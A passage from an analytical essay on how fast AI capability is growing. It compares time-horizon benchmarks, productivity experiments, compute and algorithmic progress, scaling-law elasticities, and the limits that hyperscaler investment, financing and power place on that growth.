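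The second model in the paper is more interesting and has survived better. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr),$$

where b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of reasoning (zero for models without it), and the γs are weights. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were running out of steam just as reasoning arrived, and the handover looked like one continuous exponential.

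Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about k technologies that multiply together and mature one after another, at intervals of α. While they are maturing, the product is roughly

$$f(x) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Bigl(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\Bigr)^{2}\right),$$

with x standing for time. Differentiating the exponent gives a growth rate of k − x/α, which falls steadily and reaches zero when the last technology matures. So a fixed stock of technologies gives slowing growth, and a constant rate needs new ones to keep arriving. This is awkward for any modeller with a fixed rate, whether it's five years or four months. It is also a little awkward for the theory, since the measured growth rate has risen since 2019. The obvious reply is that reasoning was a new arrival, which is fair, but it means that the theory can accommodate almost any history.

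The two-technology model and METR's exponential give nearly the same horizons up to July 2026 and diverge only after that. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, seems to fit the exponential better. One result on a revised task set isn't enough to decide between them, but another year of releases probably will be.

### Progress on real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI systems can do in actual research work and that the gap is widening, though he accepts that the trends may be accurate for the benchmarks themselves. He cites data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI agents. At an 80% success rate, the agents handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and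 broken tools.

The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which progress is very fast, is off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from how METR counts time. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would be faster, by as much as ten times on the estimate Naam cites. If the full factor of ten applied, a gap of three or four times would remain, which messier work could easily explain. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software scores it.

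A constant gap between benchmark performance and real work, however large, would change the dates but not the growth rate. With a gap of about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months at four months per doubling, and by 25 years at five years per doubling.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is therefore the one that matters here. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the report behind much of his analysis, gives figures for a slightly longer period:

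| Estimated human time for the task | Agents' success in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic curve converts these four numbers into rough horizons. If the typical lengths in the two ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's latest trend but still about twelve times as fast as the assumed rate.

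The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of about nineteen months. The curve became flatter over those months, so the agents gained much more on long tasks that they often fail than on short ones that they usually complete. On METR's own tasks, however, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If real work behaves differently, a modeller who cares about reliable automation should use a slower rate than one who accepts that people will check the output and discard half of it.

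But the nineteen-month estimate is very uncertain. It relies on extending the curve well below two hours, and the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, which alone could allow anything from a fall of a quarter to somewhat more than a doubling. The 50% figure is less uncertain, with rounding alone giving a range of roughly four to six months.

OpenAI's data also depend on which tasks its researchers chose to delegate. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks could change the average even if the AI stayed the same. OpenAI warns that staff may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved. If they delegated harder ones, as people tend to do with a capable assistant, the figures understate progress.

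METR's November measurements included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results are evidence of a weakness, but they don't give a growth rate, because a single round of testing can't show a trend. Percentage growth also can't be calculated from a starting point of zero useful designs. A modeller could reasonably believe that judgement is improving at 15% a year, but nobody has measured the rate.

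### How much faster professionals work

Economists usually care more about how much AI increases people's output than about what it can do alone. Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measures this directly in a preregistered experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks using one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%.

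Output per hour therefore rises by 8.7% a year and doubles in 8.3 years. A five-year doubling requires task time to fall by 12.9% a year, so on this measure the assumed rate is too fast by a factor of about 1.7.

The result fits with the growth in time horizons if longer horizons add fairly little value on ordinary tasks. Output per hour rises by about 5% if the time horizon doubles in seven months, and by about 3% if it doubles in four. This isn't very surprising, because a consultant who can already get a decent draft of a memo from an AI model gains only a bit from one that could also work alone for a day. The consultant still has to read the draft, check it and decide what to do with it.

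The 8% figure may be too low as a measure of the frontier. The experiment holds the tasks fixed, so it leaves out work that becomes worth doing only once a model can do it. It also found smaller gains on tasks where the model had to use tools over several steps, which is where models have improved most since. An experiment with the models of late 2026, and with people who had used them for months, could well give a larger number. A five-year doubling would require a number one and a half times as large as 8%.

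### The measures side by side

The last column of the table divides each growth rate by that of a five-year doubling.

| Measure and period | Source | Factor per year | Doubling time | Speed relative to a five-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, 2019–2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 3.3 | 7 months | 8.6 |
| 50% time horizon, since 2023 | METR, January 2026, before the correction | 6.9 | 131 days | 14 |
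| 50% time horizon, since 2024 | METR, January 2026, before the correction | 17 | 89 days | 21 |
| Time horizon, METR's earlier plot | Newsroom America | 8 | 4 months | 15 |
| Time horizon, November 2026 update | Faisal | 10 | 3.6 months | 17 |
| Agents' learning speed, since September 2025 | *EdgeBench* | 16 | 3 months | 20 |
| 50% horizon on internal research work, March–October 2026 | Calculated from OpenAI | about 5 | about 5 months | about 12 |
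| 80% horizon on the same work | Calculated from OpenAI | about 1.6 | about 19 months, very uncertain | about 3 |
| Output per hour of professionals using AI | Merali | 1.09 | 8.3 years | 0.6 |
| ECI, since September 2024 | Epoch AI | 14 points added | None | Not defined |

A five-year doubling of the time horizon is much slower than every direct estimate of its recent growth. The reliable horizon on real work might be growing slowly enough to match that rate, but the published numbers are too rough to show it. For output per hour, a five-year doubling is more optimistic than the result of the one good experiment, but close to it. The ECI has to be converted to another measure before it can be compared with the rate, and converting it to time horizons gives evidence against a five-year doubling.

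Much confusion comes from applying a rate from one row to another. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts the seven-month doubling into AI systems "over three times more capable each year", and over a thousand times as capable within six years, though it adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. But the tripling refers to the length of the tasks. If Merali's 8% is roughly right, a long-run model that used this number for worker productivity would be wrong by a factor of hundreds within six years.

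### From a few years of data to thirty

The time-horizon record covers less than eight years, and the trend since reasoning models began covers barely two. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus compares people who extend such trends to parents who see a baby double its weight in four months and expect a trillion-pound adult. He also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks are nearly all software. His objection to extrapolation is the better argument about growth, because the other two mostly concern the level of the horizon.

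The long-run result depends heavily on how soon the current doubling trend stops. Thirty years at the assumed rate contain only six doublings, which would take two years at four months each. A model that doubles the time horizon every five years until 2056 therefore reaches the same horizon as one in which the current trend lasts until late 2028 and growth then stops. Starting from tasks of one working week, both end with tasks of about sixteen months.

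Growth could also slow gradually and still reach the same total. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 2.2 times as long as the last, six doublings take about thirty years. On that path, the horizon grows about thirteenfold in the first five years, while the fixed rate allows only a doubling. The fixed rate could therefore give an accurate forecast for 2056 but a badly wrong one for 2031, and most policies depend on the nearer forecast.

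Curve fitting can't show which of these paths is more likely. The usual error bars on a doubling time reflect uncertainty about the slope if the trend continues, but the main risk is that it won't. Even a careful analyst with ECI scores in the spring of 2024 would have failed to predict the reasoning models. Someone fitting the data today could just as easily fail to predict the next breakthrough or the lack of one.

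Merali's estimate has the same weakness over long periods. If a ten-hour task takes 8% less time each year, it takes about 50 minutes after thirty years, a twelvefold increase in output per hour. With a five-year doubling, it takes just over nine minutes. Either time might be impossibly short if a person still has to read and approve the result, or a large overestimate if nobody does.

More data will help with the near future, sooner for the time horizon than for productivity. In one year, a four-month doubling multiplies the time horizon by 8 and a five-year doubling multiplies it by 1.15, so the two rates should soon be distinguishable even with METR's wide intervals. After three years, the time per task would be 22% lower at Merali's rate and 34% lower with a five-year doubling. An experiment about the size of Merali's could probably detect that difference if it used the same tasks with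 the models of 2028.

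## Deriving the rate from compute, spending and algorithms

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue. A modeller can instead build the growth rate from its parts, starting with what developers spend. Money buys chips, and the chips run for some months, which gives the training compute. Better algorithms raise training compute to effective compute, and a scaling law turns effective compute into performance:

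$$C = M\,p, \qquad E = A\,C, \qquad F \propto E^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here M is the money spent on one training run, p is the number of operations a dollar buys, A is the gain from better algorithms, and ε is the elasticity of capability with respect to effective compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run at $40 million. Epoch AI estimates the run's compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a dollar bought roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

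If M, p and A grow by the factors m, q and a each year, the growth rate of capability is

$$g = \varepsilon \ln(m\,q\,a) = \varepsilon\,(\ln m + \ln q + \ln a).$$

g is the elasticity, ε, times the logarithm of effective compute's yearly growth factor. Researchers can measure the growth of spending and chips fairly well, but they measure the growth of algorithms rather badly, and they can't measure ε until they have defined F.

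### From money to training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. An older estimate, from data up to May 2024, was four- to fivefold a year, which Epoch AI checked against known models. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. From there, fourfold annual growth predicts 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, and fivefold predicts 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4's estimated compute is between the two, at 2 × 10²⁵. Doubling every five years would have predicted less than 5 × 10²³, too low by a factor of more than forty.

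Spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth, measured in logarithms. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which matches its growth rate partly by luck, since the periods differ. Total compute spending at individual companies is rising at similar rates, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

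These rates are faster than the historical ones. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They assumed that chip performance per dollar improved about 1.38-fold a year. Together these give 3.3-fold yearly growth in compute, less than the 4.2-fold Epoch AI measured from 2018. Part of the gap is probably because the 1.38 figure is for calculations on 32-bit numbers and leaves out the one-off gains from chips that work with shorter numbers.

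Cottier and colleagues define the cost of a run as the value its hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. Hardware loses about 32% of its value a year in their formula, so a three-month run on a new $800 million cluster would cost about $64 million. GPT-4's hardware cost about that much to buy, but the estimate for its run is lower, at $40 million, partly because the formula also reduces the chips' starting value to account for their age. Purchase costs grew 2.5-fold a year, almost the same rate as run costs, so the choice of measure affects the level of spending but barely changes g.

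Neither figure includes the cost of research staff. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs when equity was included, while energy made up only 2% to 6%.

If spending on the largest training runs stopped growing, annual 1.49-fold gains in chip performance per dollar would still double training compute every 1.7 years. For compute to double only every five years, spending would have to fall by about 23% a year. The gains have been uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

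### Chips, speed and running time

A modeller can also split the growth in compute by hardware instead of by spending. Epoch AI finds that, since 2018, the number of chips per run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the running time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. These multiply to about 3.6, below the measured 4.2, because Epoch AI lacks some of these figures for some models. A modeller should use only one of the two splits, because spending already includes the cost of longer runs, and multiplying its growth by the growth in running time would count them twice.

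Running time is the component with the clearest limit. Suppose a run has to finish on a certain date. Starting earlier allows more computation but commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. If chips improve at a continuous rate of h and algorithms at a rate of s, a run of length T delivers effective compute proportional to

$$T\,e^{-(h+s)T},$$

which is greatest at T = 1/(h + s). With chips improving 1.35-fold and algorithms threefold a year, the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches the central estimate from Epoch AI, whose 90% interval runs from 6 to 14 months. Training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027, although the interval for that date spans four years.

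Without this contribution, compute would grow about 3.6-fold instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. Faster algorithmic progress brings the limit closer, because developers gain more by waiting. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best run would last less than six months.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The most quoted estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is close to threefold a year. It is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

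Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues made another estimate in 2025, using their benchmark-based capability scores. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) based its estimate on the price of running models instead of the compute used to train them.

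| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pretraining to a given accuracy in predicting text | About 3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models at a given benchmark score, after removing cheaper hardware | About 3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Training to a given capability score | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | The same | 9 (3 to 40) |
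| MIRI | Training the cheapest model to match a given score | 16 to 60 |

The wide range in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues comes mainly from a single parameter. They write a model's capability score as

$$C_m = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + b,$$

where b stands for the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, four models in each. In the LLaMA 2 family, k is 0.20 and algorithmic progress comes out at fourfold a year. In LLaMA 3.1, k is 0.12 and progress comes out at twentyfold. A low k means that extra compute helped little, so better algorithms have to explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

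MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, the rate at which the minimum cost of matching an existing model falls, rather than progress at the frontier. Catch-up can be much faster than frontier progress because a strong model can write training data for a weaker one. Many of the recent models in the data are also reasoning models, which use less compute in training and more when they run. The results are noisy, ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year across capability levels. MIRI's overall judgement is twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A modeller needs the frontier figure for the growth of F and the catch-up figure for followers' spending.

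*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three similar halving times. The 8-month figure is for training compute, the 6-month figure is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 7½-month figure is for the price of running models. Even if all three are right, a modeller can infer little about one from the others.

What counts as "algorithmic" progress is also somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the measured gain may come from better training data. It also says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

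### Why the factors aren't independent

Multiplying fivefold growth in compute by threefold progress in algorithms assumes that each would continue without the other, which is doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by a thousand at 10²⁵. The algorithm's measured advantage would grow as developers ran it on bigger clusters, even if nobody improved it.

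*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most past progress was of this kind. It estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, for models of the size typical in 2023. The switch from LSTMs, which process text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 10% a year.

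If growth in training compute slowed, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A scenario in which compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving threefold a year is therefore probably optimistic.

### Applying a scaling law

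The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of about fivefold a year for training compute and two- to sixfold a year for algorithmic efficiency. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which is a continuous growth rate of ln 15, or about 2.71, per year. The calculation still needs a value for ε.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that training loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute when developers choose the model size well. With inverse loss, 1/L, as the measure of capability, ε is 0.05 and

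$$g = 0.05 \times 2.71 = 0.135.$$

Capability then doubles every 5.1 years, which is almost exactly the rate in question.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{c_1}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{c_2}{D^{0.28}},$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The floor L∞, which they put at 1.69, is the unpredictable part of the text, and reducible loss is everything above it. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and with the best split between the two, both fractions shrink as compute to the power 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154. If capability is the inverse of reducible loss, g is 0.42 and the doubling time is 1.7 years.

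Most of the difference between 5.1 and 1.7 years comes from whether the measure counts the floor. None of it reflects the speed of AI progress, because the inputs are the same. If there is a floor, inverse loss can't keep doubling every 5.1 years. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, their model Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, inverse loss would rise by 4.5% in the first year, 3.1% in the second and 2.1% in the third, and by no more than 15% in total. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues has no floor and worked well over the range they tested, but a long-run model extends it far beyond that range.

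The required growth in inputs is an even bigger problem. With an exponent of 0.05, each doubling of capability takes a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, in effective compute. Growth of 15-fold a year achieves that in about five years, but thirty years of it would multiply effective compute by about 10³⁵, which is impossible. A modeller who defends a five-year doubling with this calculation is assuming that this expansion happens and that it yields very modest capability gains. If the expansion slows, the same exponent gives a much longer doubling time.

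### An elasticity for longer tasks

The time horizon responds to compute far more strongly than loss does. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the capability score rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in log compute, and the log of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each point of the score. Multiplying the two gives an elasticity of 0.62, so doubling effective compute makes the horizon about 54% longer.

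| Yearly growth of effective compute | Inverse loss, no floor (ε = 0.05) | Inverse reducible loss (ε = 0.154) | Time horizon (ε = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold: compute 5, algorithms 6 | 4.1 years | 1.3 years | 4 months |
| 15-fold: compute 5, algorithms 3 | 5.1 years | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 4.5-fold: flat spending, algorithms 3 | 9.3 years | 3.0 years | 9 months |
| 3-fold: flat compute, algorithms 3 | 12.6 years | 4.1 years | 12 months |
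| 1.5-fold: flat spending, no algorithmic progress | 35 years | 11 years | 2.8 years |

Even the growth in the bottom row is too fast for a five-year doubling of the time horizon. That doubling rate requires effective compute to grow by only 25% a year, about half the growth that cheaper chips alone provide, so spending would have to fall even if algorithmic research stopped. If capability is measured by reducible loss instead, a five-year doubling requires effective compute to grow about 2.5-fold a year. Flat spending and algorithms that improve 1.7-fold a year would be enough, which is a plausible combination in a long slowdown.

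The elasticity of 0.62 is uncertain, since it depends on twelve LLaMA models and on a fitted link to the time horizon. Its uncertainty is closely tied to that of algorithmic progress. LLaMA 2 implies fourfold progress and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold, but with compute growing fivefold a year, both imply that the time horizon doubles in just under four months. A lower k gives compute less credit and algorithms correspondingly more, and the total stays close to the trend that both were fitted to. (This also means that the good match with METR's measurements isn't independent evidence for the method.)

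Mixing figures from different studies breaks that link. Combining MIRI's figure of sixtyfold algorithmic progress a year with an elasticity of 0.62 and fivefold annual compute growth implies that the horizon doubles about every ten weeks, faster than METR has ever measured. A modeller should take ε and the rate of algorithmic progress from the same study where possible. The choice of study matters most if compute stops growing. In that case, the LLaMA 2 figures imply a doubling every nine months and the LLaMA 3.1 figures one every six months, without allowing for algorithms that need scale.

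Merali's 8% annual fall in task time, combined with 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, implies an ε of about 0.03 for output per hour, so doubling effective compute raises output per hour by about 2%. At that elasticity, effective compute would need to grow about 90-fold a year for output per hour to double in five years. The estimate is crude because his 13 models may not have followed the frontier trend closely, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of twenty to match the elasticity for time horizons.

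### What loss-based scaling laws leave out

Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. studied how well models predict text. Developers have since put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at hard problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each new GPT generation used to be about a hundred times larger than the last, which would have meant 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. OpenAI broke with the pattern after GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. Yet GPT-5 scored 1.05 points higher than GPT-4 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. With k at 0.168, that gain corresponds to a 500-fold increase in training compute, to about 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's published summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Even if GPT-5 had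 used that much, algorithms, including reinforcement learning, would have to account for the remaining factor of about twenty. A scaling law for text prediction can't show whether reinforcement learning will contribute as much again.

Inference compute, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it, is also missing. A model that reasons for longer or tries several solutions can do better with no further training. One way to include it is to add a second term,

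$$g = \varepsilon_E \ln e + \varepsilon_I \ln i,$$

where e and i are the yearly growth factors of effective training compute and of inference compute per task, each with its own elasticity. If ε_I were 0.1, using ten times as much inference compute would raise capability by 26%. Developers pay for training once but for inference on every task, so this growth depends heavily on falling prices. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, which leaves room for many more attempts at the same cost. Capacity is growing too. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

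Finally, a constant elasticity can't describe tasks that become possible only past a threshold. Consider a task of 100 steps that fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, going from 95% to 99% would take just under four years with effective compute growing 15-fold a year. Reducible loss would fall steadily over that period, while the success rate rose about sixtyfold. More compute could not then triple the success rate, because it can't exceed 100%.

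Benchmark scores behave similarly. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts that scores on ARC-AGI rise from 10% to 90% as the index rises by about 21 points, which takes about 18 months at the current pace, and that they change little before or after. The value of AI's work could grow more smoothly than either example, because an economy contains many tasks with different thresholds.

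## Checking how long infrastructure investment can keep growing

Rising spending has produced most of the growth in training compute, and spending can't grow faster than the world economy forever. Anyone who fixes a growth rate for thirty years therefore has to judge when investment will level off and how fast frontier capability will grow after that.

### What the largest firms spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta build many of the data centres that AI developers use. Tom's Hardware put their combined capital expenditure (capex), mainly on chips, servers and buildings, at $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how their plans for 2026 have grown since:

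| Firm | 2026 capex planned in January | Planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

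Forecasts for 2027 cover different groups of firms. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the rating agency Moody's expects the four, plus Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave, to spend more than $1 trillion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the analyst firm TrendForce expects the capex of nine American and Chinese firms to rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. TrendForce's forecast implies that growth will slow in 2027, although it had previously expected only 50% for that year.

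Very little of this money pays for training frontier models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026, or 0.2% of the four firms' capex. The rest of the capacity serves customers, runs experiments or has nothing to do with frontier AI. The largest training runs can therefore grow faster than total investment for some years by taking a larger share of it.

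That share cannot rise above 100%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Forecasts in its *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity will grow about fourfold this year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. If those rates continued, the leading developers would be using all of the world's AI compute by about 2028.

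The largest single site is xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of measurement. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

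### How soon growth at this pace becomes impossible

Suppose capex starts at $725 billion and keeps growing 77% a year, roughly its pace in 2026. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the two would be equal after

$$t = \frac{\ln(120{,}000/725)}{\ln 1.77} \approx 9 \text{ years}.$$

If world output grew 5% a year, this would take nearly ten years. The output figure is rounded, but even if the world economy were twice as large, it would take only 1.2 years longer.

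The practical limit comes much sooner. If the four firms keep increasing their data centre spending by 77% a year, it will reach a tenth of world output in about five years, which would displace a great deal of other spending. Growth at this rate will therefore probably end around 2030 or soon after, whatever happens to the technology.

Investment growth could also slow gradually. TrendForce's figures of 106% and then 60% growth correspond to continuous rates of 0.72 and 0.47 a year. If the rate kept falling by the same proportion each year, the nine firms' spending would level off at about $3.6 trillion, or 3% of today's world output. That path is at least affordable, but two data points, one of them a forecast, can't support much of a prediction.

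### Financing

Until recently these firms paid for their data centres out of profits. Free cash flow is the cash a firm has left after running costs and capex. Fitzgerald calculates that the four firms' twelve-month total has fallen 70%, to $62 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. It fell further in the third quarter, to minus $9.07 billion, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that only Microsoft of the four still had positive free cash flow that quarter.

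Lenders and shareholders cover the difference. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five technology firms issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Moody's puts the debt of the five largest cloud firms at about $770 billion. Those firms have made a further $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly don't count as debt, including about $1 trillion in data-centre leases that haven't started yet. These commitments make a sudden stop in investment in the next two years less likely, because the firms have promised to pay, but they would make a fall in demand much more damaging.

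Love and Soper (2026) report in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results. Its search advertising grew at the slowest rate in five quarters, and Amazon's online stores grew just 2%. Advertising and retail generate much of the cash for AI.

Demand for cloud computing is the best argument that investment can keep growing. In the same quarter, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Moody's thinks most of the large firms can carry more debt. Bank of America's high estimate for 2027 puts capex at $1,163 billion, which is $163 billion more than cash flow would cover, and companies of this size can borrow that much. But if capex then grew 60% for another year and the cash available for it grew 20%, the gap would be about $660 billion, four times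 as large. Financing probably limits growth first because it depends on revenue keeping up with spending every year.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains how lead times add to the problem. Investors prefer to expand in steps and see whether each one pays off before funding the next. A developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a data centre takes one to two years to build, a major upgrade to a chip factory about two, and a new leading-edge factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to investors' wait for results.

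OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of compute. At its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, that stock would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expects lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035, which means average growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI concedes that the effect could be half as large, and it hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its spending in 2025.

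### Power, and training across many sites

Even well-funded developers may have to wait for electricity. American utilities take more than 55 months to process requests for connections above 200 megawatts, and Moody's reports waits of up to ten years in some European hubs. Some developers generate power on site to start sooner, but when Epoch AI examined the question, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

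If trends continue, training clusters may need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the capacity of the largest American power plant. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a plan to spread that demand across many sites. It would use 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity at each of 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant would have a data centre nearby, and a 4,800 km optical fibre network would connect the data centres.

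Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of training data. The sites then exchange their proposed adjustments, average them and move on to the next batch. Each batch takes about five seconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and with enough fibre the whole exchange takes under a quarter of a second. Even if the sites did no computing during the exchange, training would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, which is under 1% of the cost of building the data centres, excluding about $150 billion of chips.

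The resulting run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. Google has already split a training run between neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested a similar method between data centres 1,000 km apart.

Training across distant sites has drawbacks. More links mean more failures, each site needs its own permits, and a future training method that requires more communication might not work over such distances. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power. Still, the calculation makes it hard to argue that a lack of 10-gigawatt sites will stop frontier training.

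Splitting a run doesn't reduce the total electricity it needs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that all data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and are projected to use 945 in 2030. That is growth of 14.7% a year, or almost exactly a five-year doubling. Data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, so at this pace they would take about 27 years to reach a tenth of that year's world total. It is therefore physically possible that electricity for computing could keep doubling every five years for a long time.

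### Memory and chips

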